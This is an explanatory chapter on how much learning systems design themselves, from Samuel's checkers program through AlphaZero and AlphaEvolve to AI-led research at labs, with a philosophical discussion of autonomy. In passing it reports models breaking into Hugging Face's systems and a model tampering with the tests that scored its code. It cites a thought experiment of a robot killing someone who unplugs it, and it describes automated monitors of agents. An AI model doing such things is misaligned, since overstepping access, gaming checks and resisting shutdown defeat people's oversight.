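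Samuel did not let the program change one term, the value of having more pieces than the opponent, because this term defined the program's goal. He noted that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would learn to play "give-away" checkers and would only get better at losing its pieces.

Samuel knew the list of terms was the weak point. He wrote that critics might want the program to generate its own terms, but that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do this. He couldn't define some of the ideas expert players seemed to use, so he couldn't put them on the list. He had found other useful terms more or less by accident, including one that measured how far the pieces were spread from a diagonal of the board.

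After 28 games, players described Samuel's checkers program as "a better-than-average player". The encyclopedia entry *Samuel's Checkers Player* says it later beat one of America's best players in one game, but a single win is weak evidence of strength. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that tables which scored combinations of terms worked much better than the weighted sum, but that the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

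Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, relied even more on human knowledge. Its evaluation had over 8,000 features, compared with about 6,400 in the version Kasparov had beaten in 1996. The designers tried to include every idea about evaluation they found in chess books, added terms for known weaknesses of computers, and consulted the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They also set most of the weights by hand. They built the features into special chips and allowed for additional hardware in case a new weakness appeared. Murray Campbell, one of the designers, recalled in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that after the 1996 match "we added a lot more knowledge about chess". The team had also doubled the size of the machine, which could examine up to 200 million positions a second, so the features don't fully explain the win.

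Stockfish, a free chess program, followed the same general design for years. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its evaluation at that time as a weighted sum of hand-made features, with weights set partly by its developers and partly by automatic tuning. A much simplified version might count a pawn as 1, a knight as 3 and each extra available move as 0.1. A side with one more knight, two fewer pawns and five more available moves would then score 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. The real program also had an opening book, tables of solved endgames and many rules about which lines of play to examine further. People still defined the features and programs helped set the weights, as in Samuel's work almost sixty years earlier.

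### Backgammon and chess with learned features

TD-Gammon showed in the early 1990s how well a network could play backgammon without hand-made features. Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained it through games against itself. It adjusted its estimate of each position towards its estimate of the next one, an idea close to Samuel's, and at the end of a game it used the actual result. The first version received only a plain description of the board, yet it played about as well as Tesauro's earlier Neurogammon, which used hand-made features and had learned from moves that experts had rated.

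Adding hand-made features to TD-Gammon made it much stronger. The first version with them lost 13 points in 51 games against some of the world's best players, and a later one lost a single point in 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. These versions also differed in other ways, including the number of hidden units, the amount of training and how far ahead they looked, so the results don't isolate the effect of the features. But they suggest that in 1992 a network could learn a good deal on its own and still benefit from human knowledge.

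Chess was harder. Silver and colleagues list several programs that learned to evaluate positions but kept some human knowledge in the input. NeuroChess used a network with 175 hand-made features and won 13 per cent of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program. DeepChess learned from the games of human experts and reached the level of a strong grandmaster. But such programs could not compete with the best hand-made evaluations, which were much faster to compute.

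AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, had no hand-made evaluation and no human games. Its network takes a position and returns two things, a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the result. A search procedure then plays out many possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network considers promising, and produces improved move probabilities π. The program plays both sides of a game this way, and the final result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces

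(z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the weights, the sum runs over the possible moves, and c sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Suppose the player to move went on to win, and the network had estimated v = 0.2. The first term is then 0.8² = 0.64. If the search preferred one of two moves by 75 per cent to 25, while the network rated them equally, the second term is about 0.69. Training makes the network better at predicting both the result and the outcome of the search, and the better network then improves the next search.

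AlphaZero was given the rules of chess but no knowledge of good play. People designed its search, loss function and network, and gave the network a layout that matched the squares of the board. They encoded each position as 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, which showed where each kind of piece stood in the last eight positions and included facts such as the right to castle. The search used a perfect copy of the rules to work out what each move would do. The researchers also adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and declared very long games drawn. Some design choices mattered little. For example, replacing the grid of possible moves with a plain list slowed training slightly but left the final result almost the same.

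AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games generated by 5,000 specialised chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Chess programmers objected to the conditions, which gave Stockfish a fixed minute per move and a small memory for storing positions. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six, so the conditions are unlikely to explain the whole result.

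The same algorithm and architecture also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with almost no changes to the settings. But each game needed its own training run, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Although DeepMind's method was general, each set of weights it produced was as specialised as Deep Blue's features.

### Human ideas that nobody supplied

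*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AlphaZero developed the concepts that chess players use without being given them. The researchers took about 100,000 positions from human games, calculated the value of a concept in each, and trained a probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to predict it. A penalty kept most of the probe's weights at zero, which limited how much of the concept the probe could compute itself. The concepts included the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation and 116 others that the researchers wrote, such as whether a player has both bishops.

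Probes could detect many concepts in the network. A probe halfway through its 20 blocks of layers accounted for over 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search. The controls were probes for random targets and probes that read the input directly.

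From about training step 32,000 of a million, many of the chess concepts became much easier to predict. At first, a count of the pieces was the best guide to how AlphaZero valued a position. King safety and the pieces' freedom to move became important only later. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, so they evidently don't depend on a lucky random seed. The rules of chess and the aim of winning seem to make these concepts useful to any strong player.

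The match with human ideas was incomplete. Probes did badly on some concepts, especially those about pawns, though this may partly reflect the penalty on the probe's weights. McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe disagreed most with Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search will resolve them, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them to some extent, so similar scores can serve different purposes in the two programs.

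A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The network might also encode something that tends to accompany the human concept rather than the concept itself. And because people wrote the list of concepts, the method could not find an idea that no one had thought of. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) addressed this last problem by extracting concepts from AlphaZero without a human list. AlphaZero's games contained features missing from human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the new concepts, to test whether people could understand and apply them.

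### Learning the rules, and the change to Stockfish

MuZero, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, needed even less from people than AlphaZero. It learned its own model of the game, and its search used this model instead of a copy of the rules to work out the results of moves. The model took an internal representation of the position and a move, and produced a new representation from which the network could predict good moves and the likely result. It had to capture only what was useful for planning, not reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and also learned a large set of Atari video games. People still designed the network and the search, and the software around MuZero determined which moves were legal in the actual position and who had won.

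Stockfish is a closer comparison, because its developers changed the evaluation while keeping most of the program. In 2020 they added a small neural network that takes as input the positions of the pieces relative to the kings. They reported that version 12, the first with the network, typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11. By early 2024 they had removed the hand-made evaluation altogether.

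Stockfish's first neural networks still drew on human knowledge, because they learned to predict scores from the engine's own search, which used the hand-made evaluation that the networks would replace. The search also kept many of the rules that people had written and tuned over the years.

Stockfish's success also casts doubt on part of Silver and colleagues' explanation for AlphaZero's success. They suggested that alpha-beta, the conventional chess search, suits neural networks badly because it carries their largest errors back to the choice of move, while AlphaZero's search averages errors out. But Stockfish kept alpha-beta search and became much stronger with a network. Speed was probably a greater obstacle to combining the two than the errors were. Stockfish's network runs quickly because it is small and because one move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can usually update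 the first layer instead of recomputing it.

### What learned features add to autonomy

By 2024, the strongest chess programs no longer used hand-made features to judge a position. On this measure, deep learning ranks above every other method in the table except genetic programming, which has had much weaker results in chess. Deep learning also gives a system more autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, since AlphaZero learned from games it played against itself, while Deep Blue relied on its designers' knowledge.

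The methods rank differently on the other senses of autonomy. Deep Blue and AlphaZero had the same run-time autonomy, because both chose their moves in response to an opponent without human help once a game had started. AlphaZero's weights stayed fixed during a match, while Samuel's program could keep adjusting its weights after every move, even against a human opponent, and could replace one term with another from a list that a person had written. Samuel's 1959 program therefore had more power to change its own rules during play than AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess.

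## When programs make the design choices

AlphaZero taught itself chess, but people designed its network, loss function and search. Programs can now do some of this design work by searching for an architecture, a learning rule or a training procedure, much as gradient descent searches for weights. As a result, people no longer choose every setting through which they influence the weights. DoReMi, for example, ran a search of this kind to compute how much each source of text should count in training. People still have to decide which candidates a search may try, how to score them and when to stop.

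### Searching for an architecture

One neural network can design another. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a small network, called the controller, to design convolutional networks that classify small photographs. Each round had four steps.

1. The controller wrote a design one choice at a time. For each layer it picked the height and width of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and the earlier layers that would feed into it. It gave every option a probability, and the program drew one at random.
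2. The program built that network and trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 photographs.
3. It measured the network's accuracy on 5,000 other photographs and turned the result into a reward R.
4. It changed the controller's weights in proportion to

   (R − b) × ∇ ln P

   where P is the probability that the controller had given to the design, ∇ ln P lists how fast ln P rises with each of the controller's weights, and b is a running average of earlier results.

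If a network does better than average, R − b is positive and the choices that produced it become more probable. If it does worse, they become less probable.

Zoph and Le used the cube of the network's accuracy as the reward, which made differences between good networks count for more. An improvement from 94 to 95 per cent adds 0.027 to the reward, while one from 50 to 51 per cent adds 0.008.

Each layer had 64 possible combinations of filter settings, so a 15-layer network had about 1.2 × 10²⁷ possible designs, not counting the links between layers. The controller tried 12,800. This took 800 graphics chips two weeks, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field. A single chip would have needed about 31 years.

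The search found useful structure. In one 15-layer design, removing the links that the controller had chosen between distant layers raised the error rate on the test photographs from 5.50 to 7.97 per cent. But people also contributed to the best result. For their most accurate design, Zoph and Le offered the controller smaller numbers of filters (6, 12, 24 or 36) and fixed the positions of two layers that shrink the image. They then added 40 filters to every layer of the resulting design, which lowered its error rate from 4.47 to 3.65 per cent. The best human design of a similar kind had reached 3.74 per cent, and a variant with an extra type of filter had reached 3.46 per cent.

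### Searching for the learning rule

Zoph and Le's controller could rearrange layers, but every network it designed learned by gradient descent because the search included no other learning method. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) argued that much of the success of such searches came from the options people had chosen. People had put so many good designs into earlier search spaces that elaborate methods often did only slightly better than picking at random, although Zoph and Le did find a clear advantage over random search on a language task. Real and colleagues therefore let a program search for the whole learning algorithm, using 65 basic operations such as adding numbers or multiplying a list by a number. They left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

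Each candidate was a program with three parts. Setup runs once, Predict receives an example's input and gives an answer, and Learn receives the correct answer and may change the stored numbers. The removal firm's whole method can be written in this form with six instructions. The table shows them running in the firm's first training step, for a job with one flight of stairs and two rooms that took 3 hours.

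| Part | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | rate = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Predict | prediction = weights · inputs | 0 |
| Learn | error = target − prediction | 3 |
| Learn | step = rate × error | 0.3 |
| Learn | change = step × inputs | (0.3, 0.6) |
| Learn | weights = weights + change | (0.3, 0.6) |

Together, these instructions carry out gradient descent, although none of them refers to a slope. A search that combines basic operations at random could in principle find them.

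Random search would need a great deal of luck, because Real and colleagues found that good algorithms for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10¹². Their software could test up to 10,000 candidates a second on one processor core, and at that rate testing 10¹² would take about three years. They used evolution instead, starting with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, the software picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them, usually made one random change to the copy, and removed the oldest program from the population. A change could insert or delete an instruction, rewrite one of the program's three parts, or alter a detail, such as changing the firm's 0.1 to 0.2, which would improve the result on its single record.

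Evolution started from empty programs and arrived at two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. On tasks made from small photographs, it then found algorithms that beat such networks and used techniques researchers already knew, such as averaging the weights over the course of training. When it started from an existing algorithm instead, it adapted that algorithm to the task, adding something like dropout when there were few examples and a shrinking step size when training had to be fast.

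Real and colleagues removed far more human design than Zoph and Le, but they still divided each program into Setup, Predict and Learn, and gave only Learn access to the correct answer. Both choices build in an idea of what learning is. The researchers also chose the tasks on which programs competed and a second set of tasks for picking the winner.

Five years later, *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) described a learning rule found by a machine. People had written the rule that TD-Gammon used to learn backgammon, which moved its estimate of each position towards its estimate of the next. In the 2025 system, a separate network takes in an agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and computes targets towards which the agent should move its outputs. Many agents learn from these targets in different games, while an outer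 loop adjusts the separate network's weights in the direction that would have increased the agents' rewards. Some of the quantities that the agents learned to predict had no preassigned meaning.

The researchers found one version of the rule using 57 Atari games. On those games it outperformed the rules people had designed, including MuZero's, and it also worked well in environments not used in the search. People chose the games, the general form of the agents and the kinds of output the rule could adjust.

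The two projects differ in how easily people can inspect what they produce. AutoML-Zero produces a short program, which Real and colleagues note can be easier to interpret than a rule made of numbers. Oh and colleagues' rule is itself a trained network, so no person set its weights or those of the agents it trained.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve also evolves programs, but language models propose the changes (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A user supplies a program that runs, even if it performs badly, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly generates and scores new versions.

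1. It takes earlier programs and their scores from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. One of Google's Gemini models suggests an edit, as a piece of code to find and a piece to put in its place.
3. The user's evaluation function runs the new program and scores it.
4. The program goes into the database with its score, where it can become the starting point for later edits.

The suggestions come from a language model that has learned from human-written code, so few are gibberish. Thousands of suggestions can be enough, whereas Real and colleagues had to test thousands a second for days. The model's weights also bring back the human knowledge that Real and colleagues took care to keep out of AutoML-Zero.

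AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of numbers using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the four-by-four case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found its method by rewriting a program that uses gradient descent to look for such methods. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) shows one rewrite that took 15 successive changes and altered the optimiser, the starting weights, the loss function and the hyperparameters.

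People set the loss function for a large model such as Beam. Here a program could change the loss function, because it was only a means of finding a more efficient method. The researchers' score stayed outside the marked blocks, so the program could not edit it. Arthur Samuel set the same limit in 1959, when he let his checkers program adjust every term except the one that defined its goal.

Google DeepMind also reports that AlphaEvolve sped up one heavily used routine in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which shortened the whole training by 1 per cent. Gemini models had proposed the edits, so they helped to speed up Gemini's own training. But the edits only divided the same multiplication into more convenient pieces, so they should have had almost no effect on what Gemini learned.

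A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the program as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. The program had also found better rules for deciding what a computer keeps in fast memory, in two days instead of months of human effort. These are the company's own figures. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that Google has opened the program to all its cloud customers, so outsiders can now try it. Customers run the evaluation function on their own computers.

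In all four searches, people set the limits in the table.

| Search | What it may change | What counts as better | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | Filters and links in a convolutional network | Accuracy on 5,000 photographs, cubed | 12,800 networks, with 50 passes through the data for each |
| AutoML-Zero | A program in three parts, built from 65 operations | Typical accuracy on small classification tasks | About five days, usually on 100 to 1,000 processor cores |
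| Oh and colleagues' rule | The targets for an agent's outputs | Reward in a chosen set of games | The number of agents and how long they play |
| AlphaEvolve | The blocks of code that the user marks | The user's evaluation function | As many suggestions and tests as the user pays for |

### Writing the score

As programs take over more of the design, people exercise more of their control through the score, which can be hard to write. Suppose the removal firm lets a program search for any method of estimating hours and scores each method by its average error. The winning method might be very accurate for small flats, which make up most of the records, and useless for large houses. The firm would notice this only after reading the results, and would then have to decide how much a bad estimate for a large house matters.

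*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, found this kind of trouble. The experts spent many months refining their requests as they discovered constraints they hadn't stated and scores that misdirected the search. Google DeepMind, by contrast, says it set up most of its experiments on more than 50 open problems in a matter of hours. The accounts probably differ because they involve different kinds of problems. If the aim is to fit as many spheres as possible around another sphere, the score is the number of spheres. For many other aims, people don't know exactly what to count until they have seen some candidates.

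Novikov and colleagues let a language model supply part of the score, for qualities such as simplicity that are hard to put into code. For those qualities, people write an instruction instead of a formula, as they did for the judge model that looked for cheating during Beam's training. Novikov and colleagues say the main limit of their method is that it can't handle problems where someone has to carry out each test by hand.

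### How much of the work AI systems do in laboratories

These searches cover design problems whose solutions a computer can score. Much of the work of building a model is harder to score, and AI laboratories are giving more of it to general-purpose agents. To track this, the research group Epoch AI split AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated each one from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

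Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a scale from Epoch to track AI's role in its own work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At level 0 people work without AI. At level 3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 nobody needs to be involved. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

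About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time that month, far too many for people to watch step by step. Programs do most of the checking. One screens every action beforehand. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. Another reads records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic review, about 50 of which reach a person. A supervisor may still read the result of a task, but people see very few of the decisions that led to it.

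An overall percentage doesn't show which tasks Claude leads. Fixing a data pipeline and choosing a loss function both count as research and development, but they differ in how much they shape the next model. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports how independently AI agents worked on different tasks. A team at the Zhongguancun Academy trained a language model with 7.39 billion weights and used agents throughout, including to run the computer cluster and prepare data. Nine of the project's main contributors then rated the agents' independence. They gave higher ratings for running experiments, monitoring and deployment, and said that the design of the architecture and the learning algorithm still depended more on human judgement.

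The team's choice of attention layout is an example of such judgement. Ordinary attention lets every position in a text draw on all the earlier ones, which is slow for long texts, so designers often restrict some layers to a short stretch of nearby text. The team trained trial models with one, three or five restricted layers for every unrestricted one. The 3:1 layout had the lowest loss, at 1.92. The 5:1 layout matched ordinary attention at 1.93 and ran faster than any other. The team chose 5:1, a ratio that Google had already used in its Gemma 3 models. Agents can run trials like these, but whether the extra speed is worth a loss 0.01 higher depends on what the model is for.

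In early September 2026, OpenAI published an update on its efforts to automate research. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the post mentioned that OpenAI had paused some of its training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So people at OpenAI still had revision authority over the training itself, at least enough to stop it.

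The figures on Claude and the ZGCM-1 agents come from the organisations that used them. Anthropic compiled its index from internal records such as Slack messages, and the ZGCM-1 ratings are nine people's opinions of their own project. There is less outside evidence, and its results are more mixed.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research in its February 2026 risk report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questioned the use of staff surveys, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it predates most of the rise in the index.

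Anthropic also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless concluded from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done (Kwa, 2026). His estimate assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if agents write longer programs than people do. Others at METR disagree with him.

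Specialists also disagree about how far the automation of AI research will go. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some participants expected it to speed up progress dramatically, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's position in mid-2026 was that no AI system could yet design its own successor without people, but that one might be able to sooner than most institutions were ready for.

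### The view that people still do the learning

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, see much less independence in present systems. They compare AI models with children. A toddler with a new toy may try things at random, copy another child or follow an adult's instructions, and switches between these without help. Engineers train an AI model in a separate stage for each kind of learning, with data, a loss function and a schedule they have worked out by trial and error. Learning, the three write, is "outsourced" to human experts. After release, a model learns "essentially nothing", so the experts have to adapt or replace it if the world changes.

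The first part of this argument is becoming less accurate. The agents behind *ZGCM-1* took over some of the data preparation, and by August Claude was leading a quarter of the work at Anthropic, so the experts have started to hand programs the tasks that others had outsourced to them. But these programs are separate from the model that is learning, and they work under instructions from people who still choose most of the architecture and the learning algorithm.

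The second part has held up better. When Claude leads a project to improve the next model, the copies of Claude that do the work run on fixed weights. They may write the code that trains their successor, but that code produces the weights of a different model.

Dupoux and colleagues want to build machines that learn while in use. Their design has one system that learns by observing, one that learns by acting, and a third that decides which data to use and when to switch between the other two. The third system would replace the training recipes that engineers now write by hand. They propose using an outer search modelled on evolution to find both this third system and the starting state of the other two. People would no longer choose the data or the order of the training stages, but they would still have to provide the outer search with environments and a measure of success.

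## Does learning its own weights make a system autonomous?

Nobody picks a network's weights one by one, whether people or programs design the training. This may seem to imply that a network which learns its own weights must be autonomous. The full argument has three premises.

1. No person sets the weights and representations of a trained network.
2. What no person sets, the system sets.
3. A system that sets its own workings is autonomous.

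If all three premises are true, trained networks are autonomous. But the same premises imply that the removal firm's least-squares regression is autonomous, which hardly anyone would accept. A defender could restrict the argument to weights that nobody can foresee, but it would still apply to a regression on a very large set of records. So at least one premise is false or needs a narrower meaning.

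### Who constructs the representations

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that no person sets a neural network's representations. People build the hardware, the software and the architecture, he wrote, but "the details of the internal representations are constructed by the computer, not by humans". Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, quotes this and explains his reasoning. In an ordinary scientific model, most variables stand for one thing that scientists have a name for. A network spreads each feature over many units, and each unit helps represent many features. Scientists may therefore have no concept that matches what the network represents, and Humphreys thought they might never be able to understand some of these representations. He concluded that computational methods push people away from the centre of science.

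Ratti tests this conclusion with two conditions that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 for "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons.

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, and people can verify that it does.
- Tracing: at least some of the people involved have a technical and moral understanding that connects them with how the system reaches its decisions.

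These conditions require more than a human in the loop, since a person can approve every output without understanding or influencing what the system does. Ratti adapts them to science by replacing moral reasons with the standards of a discipline, and he treats both conditions as matters of degree. In his example, the polymerase chain reaction (a laboratory method for copying DNA), tracking holds if each step meets biologists' current standards, and tracing holds if biologists can explain how the result came about. A network that detects cancer from non-medical marks left in an image fails the tracking condition, even if most of its answers are right.

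Ratti agrees with Humphreys that opacity reduces control, but he thinks how much is lost depends on what scientists want. Cancer biologists who want to explain a tumour need to match the parts of a model to genes and proteins and show how these interact. Ratti considers this impossible for the large models that predict best. Biologists who only want to sort tumours into types can compare the model's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements, whatever its weights are.

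That comparison gives less control than Ratti suggests if the test cases resemble the training data too closely. A model that relies on a hospital's marks will do well on other images from that hospital, so someone has to think to collect images without the marks.

Ratti also objects that Humphreys looks only at the representations, when people build the rest of the system and decide what counts as a good one. One of his examples is the F-beta measure, which combines precision with sensitivity:

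Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity / (β² × precision + sensitivity)

Of the two programs that looked for enhancers in DNA, one had a precision of 90 per cent and a sensitivity of 45 per cent, and the other had 50 and 80 per cent. If β is ½, the more precise program scores higher, 0.75 to 0.54, but if β is 2, the more sensitive one does, 0.71 to 0.50. The data can't determine β, because it expresses how much worse a missed enhancer is than a false lead. Designers face similar decisions throughout. They can measure the amount of computing by elapsed time, by the number of arithmetic operations or by passes through the data. In medicine, they may have to choose between a complete dataset and one that represents poorly served areas, where the records have more gaps.

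Using large models can in turn help shape the standards by which scientists judge them. Laboratories that adopt these models may come to value prediction over explanation, because the models are good at prediction. Ratti calls this the normativity of machine learning.

All this supports Ratti's claim that scientists keep partial control of a project that includes a network. It doesn't refute Humphreys's sentence about the details, because choosing β helps to select a finished network but doesn't specify what any hidden unit measures. The premise that no person sets the weights and representations is therefore mostly true if "set" means choosing them individually, with exceptions such as concept bottlenecks and weights that engineers hold at zero. But the premise is false if it means that people have no influence on them, and only that stronger claim would suggest that the system is independent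 of its makers.

### Whether learning stays within programmed bounds

Johnson and Verdicchio deny that learning frees a machine from its designers. A Roomba, a robot that cleans floors, moves in ways that depend on the room, so its owner can't say where it will be in ten minutes. But the owner can be sure it won't climb the walls, because it lacks the parts to do so. Similarly, someone who read its software and found no operation for computing the square root of 2 would know that it will never compute it. Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine a Roomba with a camera that learns to avoid Lego bricks when its owner complains. It acquires a new pattern of behaviour, but only one that its program and hardware allow. Their most extreme real example is a Microsoft program that learned racial slurs from Twitter users and began to post them. The content of its posts was unpredictable, but it didn't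 learn to do unrelated things, such as use internet banking.

They apply this reasoning to a thought experiment by Steve Omohundro, in which a chess robot kills the person who tries to unplug it. Such a robot would need sensors to detect the person, an arm or a weapon, and instructions for moving it. Somebody must have supplied these, or built the machine that supplied them. The robot's goal would also originate in a designer's choice.

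Every program has limits, but some programs' limits exclude far more than others'. A language-model agent that can write and run code can use a general-purpose computer, so reading its original software no longer shows which operations it will carry out. For example, an agent that can only add, divide and repeat steps can still approximate the square root of 2, even if its designers never included a square-root operation. It can start with x = 1 and repeatedly replace x with (x + 2/x)/2, which gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142.

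The comparison with internet banking is also outdated. The Twitter program could only post messages, but an agent with a browser and a command line can use almost any service it can log in to. Like any program, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems could do only what their software and hardware allowed, but those limits did not prevent the break-in.

For such agents, the useful bounds are the permissions that people grant. Cutting off an agent's network access is like building a chess robot without an arm. Johnson and Verdicchio's point still applies to bounds of this kind, provided that people actually limit the permissions and the limits work.

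Their claim about goals is harder to apply. In one case, a model in training tampered with the tests that scored its code. Its designers had chosen the score, but they wanted working programs, so the tampering resulted from their choice even though they didn't intend it.

Learning is also only part of what expands the range of things a machine can do. An agent needs training to use a command line well, but what it can act on depends on the tools and permissions people give it.

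### Which system does the setting

The fact that no person set a weight does not mean that the system set it. When the removal firm trained the model on a single job, the weights depended on the record of that job, the starting point and the optimiser. Neither the firm nor the model had decided how long the job would take.

Training a large network also involves chance. If two training runs differ only in the random seed and the resulting networks answer a question differently, no person chose the difference, and it would be odd to say that either network did. Johnson and Verdicchio describe a purer case, in which a trading agent breaks a tie between two companies by sending a photon at a half-silvered mirror. The agent buys shares in one company if the photon passes through and in the other if it bounces off. Nobody can predict the photon's path, and the agent doesn't determine it.

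A released network did not set its own weights. Another program applied the updates, and the network in its final form didn't exist until they were finished. A defender of the argument might reply that the data, the optimiser and the random numbers are all parts of the system. "The system" then means the whole training process, which does compute the weights. But a company usually releases only the network that this process produces, and even if the process were autonomous, it would not follow that the network was.

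Feedback during training is the best argument that a network shapes itself, but it doesn't show that the network governs its training. Each update affects the next, and in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts also become its training data. A process can affect its own later course without governing it, as a rolling snowball does when it picks up more snow as it grows.

Johnson and Verdicchio use "AI system" more broadly, to mean a program together with the people who build, run and rely on it. They compare it to a military drone, which becomes part of an operation only because people decide when to launch it and treat its strikes as acts of war. On their definition, the system does determine what happens inside it, but because the system includes people, this can't show that anything is independent of people.

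The ambiguity largely disappears when a machine keeps learning in use. In Matthias's office tower example, the elevator system adjusts its own settings while carrying passengers. It is reasonable to say that this system sets its own weights, although it learns from passenger traffic and engineers define what counts as success. Most released language models have fixed weights, so they do not keep learning in this way.

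### Dogs and children

A system isn't autonomous just because it sets its own workings. A sheepdog breeder chooses the parents and knows roughly what kind of puppy to expect, but doesn't choose the puppy's genes. Inheritance shuffles the parents' genes by chance, much as the random seed shuffles the details of a training run. If autonomy came from having workings that no person set, a stray would be more autonomous because nobody chose even its parents. People do think of strays as more independent, but that is because strays find their own food and nobody calls them back. Neither a sheepdog nor a stray's puppy set its own genes, yet a sheepdog that gathers a flock out of the shepherd's sight shows more independence than a stray's puppy on a lead.

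A person can become autonomous without having determined how their own mind works. Children do not choose their parents, first language or early schooling, and other people shape their values before they can judge them. Yet many grow up to examine those values and reject some. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise*, calls it a mistake to think that true autonomy requires starting something without relying on earlier norms. People receive norms and continually rework them, and she sees a similarity with programs that learn from their surroundings. But she doubts that the similarity goes very far, because people's norms rest on habits that take effort to break. A real surprise can therefore disturb someone's view of the world, while a program can revise its model without any comparable struggle.

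These cases count equally against the opposite inference, that a machine can't be autonomous because people determined how it works. Suppose an engineer typed in 500 billion weights by hand and happened to produce an exact copy of a trained network. Given the same inputs and the same random draws, the two networks would behave identically. They would differ only in their history, so someone deciding how closely to supervise them would have no reason to treat them differently.

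Setting some of its own weights does not by itself make a machine very autonomous. If the removal firm's model tuned itself, it would still only estimate hours.

Russell and Norvig's definition fits the premise best, since it is about relying on one's own learning. But calling a trained network autonomous in their sense means little more than that it learned. The label doesn't indicate how long the network can work unsupervised, whether it has aims it could endorse, or who should answer for what it does.

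### From Lovelace to Samuel

The dispute is older than electronic computers. In 1842, an Italian engineer, Luigi Menabrea, published an account of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. Ada Lovelace's English translation appeared in October 1843, with long notes that she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against exaggerating the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

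Machine learning complicates the words "know how" in Lovelace's statement. The researchers who built the 1986 symmetry network knew how to order a computer to learn the task, but they did not know beforehand which weights would solve it. Someone who agrees with Lovelace can say that the researchers ordered the learning, which produced the weights. Her statement is then true, but it no longer implies that people know what they have ordered.

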